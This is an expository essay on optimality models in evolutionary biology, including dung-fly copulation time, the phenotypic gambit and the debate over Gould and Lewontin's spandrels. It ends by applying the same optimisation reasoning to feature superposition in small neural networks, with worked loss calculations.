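Critics of optimality models are rightly suspicious of this kind of repair, because a modeller who may add a constraint whenever a prediction fails can make almost any trait look optimal. In this case, though, the evidence for the new constraint came from tissue and labelled sperm, and could have been found without timing any copulations. The measured values also left little room to adjust the model's prediction. The revised model was then tested on how copulation time varies with female size. Copulations last longer with larger females, who carry more eggs but also have larger storage organs, and the model matched both the slope and the intercept of that relationship. It was slightly less accurate for males who take over a female partway through laying, where it predicted a little too steep an increase in copulation time with the number of eggs left.

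The model's fit is harder to judge for virgin females. A virgin has no rival sperm to displace, so a male's gains rise much faster, and the model predicts an optimal copulation of about 11 minutes. But males copulate with virgins for as long as with other females. Adding the assumption that males cannot tell which females are virgins restores the fit. Only about 3 per cent of the females arriving at dung are virgins, so a male who treats all females alike should copulate for about 41.5 minutes, nearly the same as before.

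That is plausible, but the main evidence for the constraint is the mismatch between model and data that it was introduced to explain. The female may instead have some control over when copulation ends, in which case its length need not be the best one for the male. Testing whether males respond to virginity in any other way would help to decide between these explanations. Without such evidence, the constraint is a hypothesis, and the better fit it produces should not count as a success for the model.

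### The phenotypic gambit

None of these calculations includes a gene. Sober notes in *Philosophy of Biology* that Parker offered no evidence of a gene for copulation time, and that many evolutionary biologists still took his model seriously, as they had Fisher's model. According to Rice, in place of genetic detail the model uses the usual idealisations of an infinite population, random mating and perfect inheritance, the last of which here means that the flies reproduce asexually. The model also leaves out how long the ancestors of today's flies copulated and which mutations changed that duration.

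In 1984 the biologist Alan Grafen named this practice the phenotypic gambit, after the phenotype, an organism's observable traits. The modeller assumes that each strategy has its own gene variant, which offspring inherit intact, and that mutation has already supplied every strategy on the list. Hardly anyone believes this of a real animal, but the modeller bets that the true genetics would lead the population to the same outcome. For dung flies, the strategy is a rule rather than a fixed number of minutes, because a male adjusts how long he copulates to his own size and the female's.

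Sickle-cell anaemia shows how the bet can fail. People have two copies of a gene for part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. In regions with malaria, people with one ordinary copy and one sickle copy do best, because the sickle copy gives considerable protection against malaria. People with two ordinary copies lack this protection, and people with two sickle copies have severe anaemia.

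If people reproduced asexually, like the flies in Parker's idealised population, carriers of one sickle copy would have only carrier children and would eventually replace everyone else. Sexual reproduction separates the two copies, so on average only half the children of two carriers are carriers themselves. A quarter have two ordinary copies, and a quarter have anaemia.

Suppose that people with two ordinary copies leave 85 per cent as many children as carriers do, and that people with two sickle copies leave none. Let *q* be the proportion of copies that are sickle. A sickle copy is paired with an ordinary one with probability 1 − *q*, and only then is it passed on, so its average success is 1 − *q*. The average success of an ordinary copy is 0.85(1 − *q*) + *q*. The proportions stop changing when these are equal, at *q* = 0.15/1.15, or about 13 per cent. About 23 per cent of newborns are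 then carriers, and nearly 2 per cent have anaemia. An optimality model that picked the best of the three conditions would have predicted only carriers.

The population returns to 13 per cent from any mixture of the two copies, so the outcome still has an equilibrium explanation, but that explanation has to include the rules of inheritance. Inheritance may constrain copulation time less, because if many genes each affect it slightly, selection can shift it a little at a time without depending on one unstable combination. Parker's data do not show whether copulation time is inherited this way.

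A mathematical result gives the gambit some general support. Potochnik (2007), in *Optimality Modeling and Explanatory Generality*, cites work by Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman showing that long-term evolution converges on an optimum or a stable strategy whatever the genetic system, provided that selection on the trait stays constant long enough for many mutations to arise. In the sickle-cell case, for instance, a rare copying error might put both versions of the gene on one chromosome, and parents could then pass on both together. The result does not apply over short periods, or where the environment keeps changing the fitness of the alternatives.

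### Whether genes would improve the explanation

The geneticist Richard Lewontin regarded optimality models as a shortcut that biologists should give up once they could model the genetics directly. Potochnik thinks that for some questions the genetic model would be the worse explanation even if it predicted better.

Her example is the number of eggs that birds lay, which tends to increase from the equator towards the poles. Far from the equator, winter food shortages keep bird populations small, and spring brings far more food than the survivors need, so parents can raise large broods. Selection may have favoured genes for larger clutches in one species and an ability to adjust the clutch to the available food in another. A model that included the genetics of one species would hide what that species has in common with the rest.

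She requires an explanation to include the causes that the question is about, and adding any further cause must not greatly change how probable the outcome is. The second condition rules out the optimality model of sickle-cell anaemia, because the rules of inheritance reduce the expected proportion of carriers from 100 per cent to 23 per cent. Among explanations that meet both conditions, she prefers the most general, meaning the one that fits the most possible systems. In a later paper, *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008), she describes a weak use of optimality models, in which the modeller claims only that the model accurately represents selection's part in the outcome. She thinks biologists seldom claim more.

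On Potochnik's account, an optimality model describes one part of the causal process, selection, and omits the others. Rice calls this a "censored" causal explanation and argues that optimality models explain in a different way. He first argues that a model with false assumptions can still predict correctly if those assumptions imply the right number, so Eshel and Feldman's result cannot show that optimality models explain. He makes the same objection to Steven Orzack and Sober, who treated a close enough fit as a sign that selection was a sufficient explanation.

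The complaint is sound, but it only partly weakens Potochnik's argument, because she says at the outset that she is comparing models already known to be accurate. She can no longer be sure, though, that optimality models will *often* be the best explanation of long-term evolution, because somebody has to check the accuracy of each one.

Rice's point about generality is stronger. The number of systems a model fits depends on how precisely it specifies its quantities, and leaving out causes doesn't necessarily make it more general. Parker's model fits very few populations when *s* is fixed at 156 minutes and *c* at 0.061, and a loosely specified genetic model might fit more. If both values are left open, the rule applies to any animal whose gains diminish while it stays in one place. Potochnik's argument therefore supports the general rule better than it supports the calculation that gave 42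 minutes.

Rice's main objection is that an optimality model does not represent any part of the evolutionary process, including selection. He illustrates this with lapwings, birds that walk a few paces, stop, and look for insects. A longer walk takes the bird to ground it has not yet searched but uses more energy. The model has one curve for the benefit and another for the energy used, and the best distance is where the gap between them is widest. The model does not represent generations of lapwings, and the population need not have passed through the points on either curve. Rice also regards this trade-off as non-causal, like the one between sons and daughters, because neither the chance of searching the same ground twice nor the energy used causes the other.

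He is right about the history of the population, which Parker's model leaves out. But the model's curve *g*(*t*) describes a physical process inside the female. When Parker and his colleagues had that process wrong, their predictions for small males were wrong too, and a more accurate account of how sperm move corrected those predictions. The correction did not change the trade-off between time spent copulating and time spent searching.

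Rice also argues that many optimality models need their false assumptions because the mathematics would not apply without them. His main example is the assumption of an infinite population. For the dung flies, a large finite population would be enough. Even the small advantage of mating for 42 minutes rather than 36 would outweigh chance unless there were no more than a few hundred breeding flies. The assumption of asexual reproduction is riskier because a larger population does not make it any closer to true. In the sickle-cell case, that assumption gives the wrong answer at any population size.

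## Gould and Lewontin's spandrels

Fisher, Hamilton and Parker each took a trait and asked why selection would favour it. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin thought biologists had come to ask this about nearly everything and accepted the answers too easily. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), they named the habit after Dr Pangloss, a Voltaire character who believed that everything is for the best and that noses exist to carry spectacles.

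Gould and Lewontin attacked adaptationism, the view that natural selection is the main or only important cause of most traits, or at least the main thing to look for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Fisher's 1930 book as adaptationism's central text. Gould and Lewontin agreed that selection is the most important mechanism of evolution, but they objected to treating it as the only one that matters. They quoted Darwin's description of it as "the main, but not the exclusive means of modification".

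Gould and Lewontin make three criticisms of biologists: they confuse what a trait does now with the reason it arose, they test their explanations badly, and they overestimate how much of evolution is due to selection. A reader could accept any one of these criticisms and reject the other two.

### The dome of St Mark's

The great dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular surface under the dome. Each of the four triangles has a mosaic with an evangelist at the top. In the narrowing space below him, a man representing a biblical river pours water from a pitcher. Gould and Lewontin point out that anyone who puts a dome on rounded arches gets these triangles, and that the mosaicists then made good use of them. The mosaics fit so well, though, that a visitor might think the architect made the triangles to hold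 them.

Gould and Lewontin called the triangles spandrels, and biologists now use the word for a trait that exists as a by-product of other traits and was not itself selected for.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett disputed the architectural example. Something has to fill the corners under a dome, but he argued that builders had several ways to fill them, and that the builders of St Mark's chose these surfaces largely for their looks. If so, the spandrels are closer to adaptations. Robert Mark, writing on the engineering of the building, replied that Dennett had neglected the technical reasons for the shape.

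The biological argument does not depend on the dispute about Venice, but the dispute shows that calling something a by-product requires specifying the alternatives. The triangles are a by-product if the builders could only choose between a dome with them and no dome, but if the builders could also have filled the corners differently, they may have chosen the shape for its own sake.

### Dividing an organism into traits

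An optimality model requires a trait to optimise. Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists usually identify one by dividing the organism into parts and assuming that each can change independently. Their example was the human chin, which they regarded as the result of two regions of the jaw growing at different rates. Selection may never have acted on the chin itself, and biologists who treated it as a separate trait explained its origin incorrectly.

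When a part works less well than it could, biologists often explain this as a trade-off with some other part. Gould and Lewontin objected that this lets biologists count every imperfection as further evidence of good design. The objection is weaker where someone has measured the trade-off, as Parker did when he timed the dung flies' searching and guarding.

Whether a trait counts as optimal can also depend on how it is defined. Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, discusses an example from the philosopher Tim Lewens, in which an animal runs on its hind legs and does not use its forelegs. Long hind legs and short forelegs would suit it best, but in this species the two pairs lengthen together, so selection for speed produces four long legs. Selection has spread the worse variant if the trait is the length of the forelegs, but the best variant available if the trait is the length of all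 four legs. A modeller therefore has to justify the definition of a trait before calling it optimal.

### What a part does now and why it exists

A display at Boston's Museum of Science suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* used its tiny front legs to help it rise from a lying position. Gould and Lewontin did not doubt that the animal used them for something. But its ancestors had longer front legs, so a biologist has to explain why they shrank. A use for small legs is a claim about what Tinbergen called survival value, and it does not explain how the legs evolved. Gould and Lewontin thought the shrinkage was probably a side effect of growth changes that enlarged the head and hind legs.

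Gould and Lewontin had better evidence about a pattern in seashells that the palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher had studied. Its slanting, often V-shaped lines recur throughout the molluscs as ridges, grooves, colours and mineral structures. In many species the pattern seems to have no use. Some clams with coloured chevrons live buried in sediment, and in others a thick outer layer covers the chevrons. The pattern is useful in a few species. One flattened clam, *Corculum cardissa*, has translucent triangles in its shell that let light through to the algae living beneath them.

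If biologists had studied only *Corculum*, they might have concluded that the pattern evolved to let in light. Seilacher thought the pattern came from the way the shell-forming tissue grows, and simple computer simulations of growth can produce it. He also noticed that it varies a great deal in species where it seems useless and much less where it appears to have a function. We would expect this if selection removes the less useful versions, so the amount of variation helps to show whether the pattern has a function in a given species.

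Dennett defended reasoning from structure to purpose. He compared biologists to engineers who take apart a rival's product and assume every part is there for a reason. The comparison is imperfect because a manufacturer pays for each part and can redesign the product from scratch, while an animal inherits most of its parts.

Gould and Lewontin ended their paper with a story about this kind of reasoning. The philosopher Herbert Spencer told Francis Galton to begin studying fingerprints by asking what the ridges are for. Spencer then explained at length that the ridges protect the delicate openings of the sweat glands, which he thought were in the valleys between the ridges. Galton replied that the openings are on top of the ridges. Spencer's guess was precise enough for Galton to refute, but Gould and Lewontin were more worried about what biologists do after such a refutation.

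### One story after another

Gould and Lewontin complained that when an adaptive explanation fails, biologists usually replace it with another adaptive explanation. Biologists first thought the zigzag edges of clam shells strengthened the shell, then that they worked as a sieve to keep out large particles. They first saw horns and antlers as weapons against predators, then as signals in competition between males. Gould and Lewontin accepted that the newer explanations might be right, but asked why nobody had considered a non-adaptive explanation after the first one failed.

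Their main example was an experiment by David Barash on mountain bluebirds. He put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. He counted how often each returning male aggressively approached the stuffed bird and his own mate. Both kinds of aggression fell over the three trials, and aggression towards the females almost disappeared. Barash explained the decline by saying that a rival threatens a male's paternity only before the eggs are laid.

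But each male had seen the same stuffed bird three times, and may have learned that it was harmless. Gould and Lewontin proposed waiting until after the eggs were laid to show males the stuffed bird for the first time, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

Eugene Morton and colleagues then repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds and found that males were not aggressive towards their mates at any stage. They suggested that replacement females might be scarcer in this species, so a male that drove his mate away might not find another. With that addition, evolutionary theory fitted both results. Gould and Lewontin asked what use a theory is if no careful study can count against it.

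Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, answered that non-adaptive stories are just as easy to invent. The proposal about *Tyrannosaurus* was such a story until somebody measured how the limbs of related animals scale with their heads. If adaptationism is untestable because a failed story can always be replaced with another, then so is the view that several causes matter.

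The biologist John Maynard Smith gave a different defence, arguing with Parker that optimality models test whether a biologist has understood the constraints, not whether animals are optimal. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, explains why this could be useful even if constraints are common. Constraints are often hard to discover directly, but a biologist who finds a gap between the predicted optimum and the real animal can infer that one may be present and perhaps where to look.

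This defence works when independent evidence supports the proposed constraint, as it did for the indirect route of sperm in female dung flies. Morton and colleagues had no such evidence about spare female bluebirds. Orzack and Sober also require an independent reason for any new constraint, and they reject the general assumption that a model fails only because its author misunderstood the animal.

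Mayr replied in 1983 that the fault lay in careless work, not in the adaptationist programme itself. According to Godfrey-Smith, Mayr defended the programme by claiming that asking what an organ is for had led to every advance in physiology. That is an exaggeration, and it leaves part of Gould and Lewontin's criticism unanswered. Physiology mostly concerns how organs work now, so success there does not show that biologists can tell why the organs evolved.

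Dennett went further and said that adaptationist thinking "is not optional" in biology. Godfrey-Smith compares this to Kant's claim that no Newton would ever explain a blade of grass by natural laws without design. Kant made that claim in 1790, less than seventy years before Darwin published the *Origin*.

### Alternatives to direct adaptation

Evolution can occur without selection. In a finite population, chance affects which animals leave more young, so one gene variant can replace another without being any better. This process, called genetic drift, can even override selection. In a population of *N* animals, a variant with an advantage *s* often loses to a worse one when *Ns* is about 1 or less. For 1,000 animals, that means an advantage of 0.1 per cent or less.

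Drift also removes most useful mutations soon after they appear, while only a few animals carry them. A new mutation with a selective advantage of *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the population, so one with a 1 per cent advantage has about a 2 per cent chance. Gould and Lewontin concluded that biologists cannot assume the right mutation will eventually arise and spread.

A part can also change because selection acts on something else. Among adults of one warm-blooded species, brain weight rises roughly as body weight to a power between 0.2 and 0.4. Many biologists, Gould included, had looked for an adaptive reason for this before the geneticist Russell Lande used breeding experiments on mice to show that selection for body size alone produces a power of 0.35. At that rate, mice bred to half their ancestors' weight have brains about 78 per cent as heavy as their ancestors',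 which is large for their bodies even though nobody selected for brain size.

Development restricts which evolutionary changes are possible. An error early in an embryo's growth disturbs everything that follows, so the early stages evolve very little. Gould and Lewontin thought that such constraints explain more about the basic body plans of animals than selection does. Some European biologists made the stronger claim that an unknown internal mechanism produced body plans, but Gould and Lewontin rejected this as close to mysticism.

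They also separated selection from adaptation. A mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays will spread, but if food limits how many young survive, the population is no better off. Conversely, corals and sponges often have shapes that suit the local current because the current molded them as they grew. Even genetically identical parts of one colony can take different forms in different places.

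Even when selection produces an adaptation, others may be equally good. Land snails of the genus *Cerion* that live on windy, rocky coasts usually have white, thick, squat shells. The snails can develop white shells in at least two ways, thick shells in two and squat shells in three. All 12 combinations occur in the Bahamas. Selection explains why the shells are white, thick and squat, but Gould and Lewontin saw no point in asking why one island's combination is better than another's, because the difference probably comes from history.

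The last alternative is that an organism comes to use what began as a by-product, as with the clam's windows. If blushing turned out to be a sexual signal, that would not explain why blood is red.

Mayr replied that all these alternatives are "ultimately based on natural selection". This is false of drift but partly true of the others, because they usually involve selection at some point. But selection for smaller bodies explains a mouse's brain size only together with the rule relating brain growth to body growth, which Mayr treats as a detail.

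Gould and Lewontin's examples show that each alternative can happen, but not how often it does. This is a weakness in their argument, because they accused biologists of admitting the alternatives in principle and then assuming they were rare. To show that the alternatives are common, someone would have to study a large sample of traits.

### Three kinds of adaptationism, or one

Such a survey would test only what Godfrey-Smith calls empirical adaptationism, the claim that selection is so powerful, and constraints so few, that biologists can largely predict evolution from selection alone. He distinguishes it from two other kinds of adaptationism, and none of the three implies either of the others. Explanatory adaptationism holds that the apparent design of organisms is the central problem of biology and that selection solves it. Methodological adaptationism is a research policy of looking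 for adaptation first.

For example, Godfrey-Smith thinks that the biologist Richard Dawkins mainly holds the explanatory kind of adaptationism. The geneticist Motoo Kimura argued that mutation and drift account for most genetic variation at the molecular level. Dawkins can accept this, because even if selection explained only 1 per cent of molecular change, he would regard it as the 1 per cent that produced eyes and wings. Most of Gould and Lewontin's alternatives are compatible with that position.

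Godfrey-Smith doubts, however, that biology alone can establish that apparent design is especially important to explain. Eyes may impress us more than toenails, but both evolved, and a biologist can reasonably want to explain both. He thinks apparent design matters most in arguments about religion and our place in nature, and biologists need not let those arguments shape their research.

Novick accepts that the three kinds of adaptationism are logically separate but argues that the empirical and methodological kinds depend on the explanatory kind for their justification. Selection may explain why a trait beat the other variants in a population without explaining why certain other variants never arose. A biologist who thinks that development explains most of evolution could accept the explanation by selection and study why those variants never arose. To exclude this biologist, an adaptationist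 has to say that the question selection answers matters more, which is explanatory adaptationism. Similarly, looking for adaptations first is best only if one most wants to find adaptations.

The argument depends on a strict definition of "adaptationist". Novick counts a view as adaptationist only if it rules out the main rival views, and admits that this has the form of a "No True Scotsman" argument. A biologist could reasonably apply the word to the claim that selection alone predicts most traits, without ranking any questions. Novick's separation of the questions is still useful, because an optimality model compares the variants in its strategy set and so cannot explain why the set contains those variants and no others.

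### Present, important or sufficient

To test empirical adaptationism, Orzack and Sober separate three claims about a trait:

- Selection played some part in its evolution.
- Selection was an important cause of it.
- Selection is sufficient to explain it, and the trait is the best of the variants available locally.

Suppose two gene variants differ in fitness by *s* in a population of size *N*. If 2*Ns* is far below 1, selection is present, but a biologist can ignore it and predict the outcome just as well. If 2*Ns* is about 1, selection is important, but a prediction that ignores drift will be wrong. In the sickle-cell case, selection is important but not sufficient, even in an infinite population.

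They propose to test sufficiency with a model in which selection is the only evolutionary force. Selection is sufficient if the model's predictions fit so well that adding drift, mutation, migration or genetic constraints would not significantly improve them. Predicting the right direction of a trend is not enough, because other forces may have stopped a population short of the optimum. Most published tests checked only a trend, so at best they showed that selection was important.

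Orzack and Sober also want biologists to set the standard of fit in advance. They cite one set of wasp sex-ratio data in which two biologists saw "incredible precision" and another saw "a great deal of scatter". The measured fit also depends on the statistic. Hamilton's formula predicts no sons for a lone mother. One common test divides by the predicted number, so a single son makes the misfit infinite, while a correlation across different numbers of mothers might still be strong.

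Orzack and Sober also require that individuals not differ in how well they fit the prediction. A population can have the predicted average even if no animal in it behaves as predicted. Fisher's sex-ratio theory has difficulty meeting this standard because it doesn't specify the mix of sons and daughters in each family. They reply that the predicted mix has an advantage in a finite population, where chance keeps disturbing the ratio. Godfrey-Smith would not count a stable mixture of different individuals against adaptationism.

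Among hundreds of studies, Orzack and Sober found only two sets of studies that met both requirements. The first set was on female digger wasps, which either dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug, and make this choice about 12 times in a lifetime. In New Hampshire, the observed mix of choices matched the model and the females did not differ significantly from one another. The same model failed in Michigan.

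The second set concerned the sex ratios of the wasp *Nasonia*. Orzack and his colleagues compared 12 strains from one population. Most followed the predicted trend, but none matched the predicted ratios closely, and some were further off than others. Orzack and Sober conclude that selection was important but not sufficient, and suspect that genetics stopped the wasps from reaching the optimum.

They suggest that 40 or 50 studies of this quality could settle the matter. If 45 out of 50 traits proved optimal, they would accept adaptationism. That total would be weak evidence if biologists had chosen the traits because they looked adaptive. Godfrey-Smith warns against generalising to all traits from success with foraging or other behaviour that biologists picked for this reason.

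Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher made the main published criticism, arguing that the test favours adaptationism because a model with only selection passes if it fits, even when a model with only drift would fit just as well. Orzack and Sober say that such a tie calls for more evidence, but Godfrey-Smith agrees with the critics that the main statement of their test leaves this out. He would compare selection models with other models of similar complexity to see which predicts best.

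The human sex ratio shows why this matters. Orzack and Sober think selection is probably sufficient to explain it, because the ratio at the start of reproduction fits the prediction and comparisons of families have found no genetic variation in the ratio. But an even division of X and Y sperm would also produce a ratio near one to one. Orzack and Sober reply that this division cannot explain the excess of boys at birth. The excess is some evidence against the simplest version of the rival explanation, but it does not show that selection adjusted the ratio.

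Novick raises a different problem, drawing on work by Mingjun Zhang. In one hypothetical population, split into small groups, drift carries one group through a poorly adapted state that selection would normally prevent. Selection then improves the group, and migrants spread the new trait everywhere. In a second population, the same variants exist from the start and the best one spreads by selection. A selection-only model correctly predicts the same result for both, although the first population needed drift to get there. A good fit therefore supports a claim about the outcome but does not show how the population reached it.

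Significance tests also pose a problem, because any simplified model is slightly wrong and a large enough sample will reveal the error. With enough timed matings, a test would reject even the dung-fly model, although its error corresponds to almost no loss of fitness for a male. A biologist should therefore report the size of the fitness loss as well as whether the error is statistically significant.

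### Checks for an optimality claim

Before collecting data, researchers should write down the alternative explanations and what each predicts. Doing so would have shown Barash that he needed a second group of males that first saw the model bird after the females had laid. Researchers should also list the strategies they are comparing and their reasons for leaving others out, since a trait can look optimal because the modeller excluded better alternatives. If the prediction fails, they need separate evidence for any constraint they add afterwards.

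They also need a null model, which predicts what would happen without selection on the trait. For the brains of small mice, the null model predicts that selection on body size alone makes brain weight scale as body weight to the power of 0.35. Relatively large brains would support a special explanation only if they were larger than this model predicts. For a neural network, the null model could be a network with the same architecture that is untrained, or trained on a task that should not favour the structure.

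The optimality model must then predict a number, judged by a standard of fit set in advance, and do better than the null model.

Finally, biologists can compare lineages. If a species is more like distant relatives that live the same way than close relatives that live differently, selection has probably shaped it more than ancestry has. Tim Clutton-Brock and Paul Harvey compared primates to ask why males are larger than females in some species. They found more support for competition between males than for the idea that the sexes use different resources. However, ten species that inherited a trait from one ancestor count as a single case, so this method requires a trait that evolved several times. Networks trained separately from different random weights come closer to independent cases, but a structure that appears in all of them could still be a by-product of their shared design.

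## Small networks that store more features than they have dimensions

Trained networks often contain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Superposition is one proposed explanation. A layer with 100 neurons has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more than 100 features if some of their directions overlap. Overlapping features interfere with one another, but this causes little error if they are seldom active together.

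In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues tested this idea on very small networks. They generated artificial data whose features they knew, because nobody has a complete list of the features in a large language model.

### The model and its loss

Each input is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. A feature has probability *p* of being active, in which case its value is a random number between 0 and 1, and otherwise its value is zero. Features with a small *p* are called sparse. The network compresses the *n* inputs into a smaller number *m* of hidden values, then tries to reproduce the inputs:

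*h* = *Wx*, *x*′ = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*).

Here *W* is a grid of weights with one column for each feature, and the column *Wᵢ* is that feature's direction in the hidden layer. The same weights turn the hidden values back into *n* outputs. The bias *b* adds a constant to each output, and the ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The loss is the average over all inputs of

*L* = Σ *Iᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′)²,

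where *Iᵢ* is the importance of feature *i*.

The strategy set is again every setting of the weights *W* and *b*, and the quantity to minimise is the average loss. The main constraint is the narrow hidden layer. The design also constrains the network to use the same weights for compressing and reading out, and to undo the interference with only one ReLU step.

Without the ReLU, the network is linear, and its loss has roughly the form

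Σ *Iᵢ*(1 − ‖*Wᵢ*‖²)² + Σ *Iⱼ*(*Wⱼ* · *Wᵢ*)²,

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first sum is large when the network leaves important features out. The second measures interference, which is zero only when the directions are at right angles. In a linear network, storing an extra feature never reduces the first sum by more than it adds to the second, so the best network keeps the *m* most important features and drops the rest.

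The ReLU makes some of this interference harmless. If only one feature is active and its overlap with a second pushes the second output below zero, the ReLU correctly sets that output to zero. Two features in opposite directions therefore interfere only when both are active. A negative bias can remove small positive interference by pushing it below zero, but it also weakens the active feature's output.

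Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five features of varying importance and two hidden dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

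### Two features in one dimension

We can work out the smallest case by hand. It has two equally important features that share one hidden dimension, and the network has no bias. The average of *x*² is *p*/3 for each feature, and the average of *x*₁*x*₂ is *p*²/4. We compare three pairs of weights.

With weights (1, 0), the network reproduces the first feature exactly and always outputs zero for the second. The loss is the average square of the second feature, *p*/3.

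With weights (1, −1), the hidden value is *x*₁ − *x*₂. If only one feature is active, the network reproduces both correctly. If both are active, the output for the larger feature is too low by the smaller feature's value, and the output for the smaller feature is zero, so both errors equal the smaller value. The average square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 1/6. Both features are active with probability *p*², so the loss is 2 × *p*²/6 = *p*²/3.

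With both weights equal to 1/√2, the features share one direction, and each output is the average of the two inputs. Each output is off by half the difference between the inputs, so the loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4.

| Arrangement | Loss | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one feature (1, 0) | *p*/3 | 0.0333 | 0.3000 |
| Opposite directions (1, −1) | *p*²/3 | 0.0033 | 0.2700 |
| Shared direction (1/√2, 1/√2) | *p*/3 − *p*²/4 | 0.0308 | 0.0975 |

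When the features are rare, opposite directions have by far the lowest loss. When both are nearly always active, the shared direction has the lowest loss, because the average of the two inputs is a reasonable estimate of either. The two arrangements have equal losses at *p* = 4/7, or about 0.57.

The lengths of the weights in the table are not optimised. No other pair of weights with the same sign gives a lower loss than the shared direction shown, but opposite directions give a slightly lower loss with longer weights. At *p* = 0.9, making both weights 16 per cent longer reduces the loss from 0.270 to 0.247. Choosing the best common length at each *p* moves the crossover only from 0.57 to 0.58.

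Elhage and colleagues made a similar comparison, but their strategy set contained only (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). Without the shared direction, opposite directions appear to be best for every *p* below 1. At *p* = 0.9, however, opposite directions have nearly three times the loss of the shared direction. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a comment on this case by Tom McGrath, published with the original paper. McGrath calculated the exact expected loss for the network without a bias and found an additional "confused feature" regime. When both features are important and often active, their weights can settle near 1/√2 each, which is the better alternative that the original comparison left out.

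The result also depends on the network having no bias. With a bias, a network that drops the second feature can output that feature's average value, *p*/2, instead of zero. This lowers its loss from *p*/3 to *p*/3 − *p*²/4, which equals the loss of the shared direction, so sharing a direction is no longer better.

The best weights also depend on how important each feature is. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance *I*, then in the network without a bias, dropping the second gives a loss of *Ip*/3, while storing the two in opposite directions gives a loss of (1 + *I*)*p*²/6. Opposite directions are better when *p* is below 2*I*/(1 + *I*), which is about 0.18 if the second feature is one tenth as important as the first. As *p* falls past this threshold, the best weights jump from (1, 0) to (1, −1), because the two loss curves cross. Physicists call this kind of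 jump a first-order phase change, and a map of where the jumps occur is a phase diagram.

Elhage and colleagues did the same for three features in two dimensions. They compared four arrangements but left out the one where the three directions are 120 degrees apart. This time the omission matters little when the features are rare. If they are equally important and the network has no bias, the omitted arrangement has a loss of about 0.375*p*², which is higher than the 0.333*p*² for an opposite pair plus a third feature at right angles to it.

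### Dividing dimensions among many features

A list of candidates soon becomes unmanageable as the number of features grows. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, instead treated the hidden dimensions as a budget to be divided among the features. They defined the capacity of feature *i* as

*Cᵢ* = (*Wᵢ* · *Wᵢ*)² / Σⱼ (*Wᵢ* · *Wⱼ*)²,

where the sum includes feature *i* itself. Capacity is the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. It is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair and 2/5 for each feature in a regular pentagon. A feature that the network drops has a capacity of 0. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions.

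At the best allocation, moving a little capacity from one feature to another cannot reduce the loss. A little more capacity must therefore reduce the loss equally for every feature whose capacity is between 0 and 1. For some features, the reduction would be larger than this even when they already have a full dimension, so the network gives them a full dimension. For others, even the first bit of capacity would reduce the loss by less, so the network drops them. Biologists used the same kind of reasoning to predict when a male dung fly should leave a female.

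Whether any features share a dimension depends on how the gains change as a feature gets more capacity. If each increase helps less than the one before, spreading capacity across more features can reduce the loss. If each increase helps more, it is better to give some features a full dimension and others nothing.

Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a different network, which squares its hidden values instead of applying a ReLU. It must output a single number, Σ *vᵢxᵢ*², where *vᵢ* is the importance of feature *i*. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their kurtosis *k*, the average of *x*⁴, is high if a feature is usually near zero but occasionally large. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

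Once the lengths of the weights are optimal for a given allocation, the gain from a little more capacity for feature *i* is

2(*k* − 1)²*vᵢ*² / [(*k* − 3)*Cᵢ* + 2]².

If *k* is above 3, the denominator grows with *Cᵢ*, so the gain from adding capacity shrinks and it can be optimal for features to share dimensions. If *k* is below 3, the gain grows with capacity, and each feature gets either a full dimension or nothing. If *k* is exactly 3, the gain does not depend on capacity, and sharing has no advantage.

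For example, suppose a network has one dimension for two features, each with importance 1. Giving the whole dimension to one feature leaves a loss of *k* − 1, while sharing it equally leaves 4(*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1). Sharing therefore reduces the loss from 8 to 3.2 when the kurtosis *k* is 9, but raises it from 1 to 1.33 when *k* is 2.

Sparse features tend to have high kurtosis. If a feature takes a uniformly random value between −1 and 1 with probability *p* and is zero otherwise, its kurtosis is 1.8/*p*, which is above 3 when *p* is below 0.6. This threshold is close to the 4/7 in the earlier example by coincidence, because the two networks have different inputs, outputs and losses.

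With six features and three neurons, a feature at least 2.5 times as important as each of the others gets its own dimension, however sparse the features are, as measured by kurtosis. Scherlis and colleagues also trained networks of this size and obtained a phase diagram similar to the calculated one.

The capacity argument explains why the most important features get their own dimensions and the least important get none, but it does not determine how the features in between are arranged. In the squaring network, features that share dimensions form one large group in which any two may overlap. In the ReLU networks, they form small separate groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has derived the boundaries of the phase diagram for the original ReLU network, and researchers still find them by training networks and measuring the result.

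### Does training reach the optimum?

None of these calculations shows that gradient descent will reach the best weights, and in the two-feature network without a bias it often will not.

Suppose both weights start positive and fairly small. The inputs are never negative, so the hidden value and both outputs cannot be negative. The ReLU therefore has no effect, and the network behaves like a linear one. If the training steps are small enough, the weights always move towards 1/√2 each and never change sign. The same happens with two negative weights, which end at −1/√2 each and give the same outputs.

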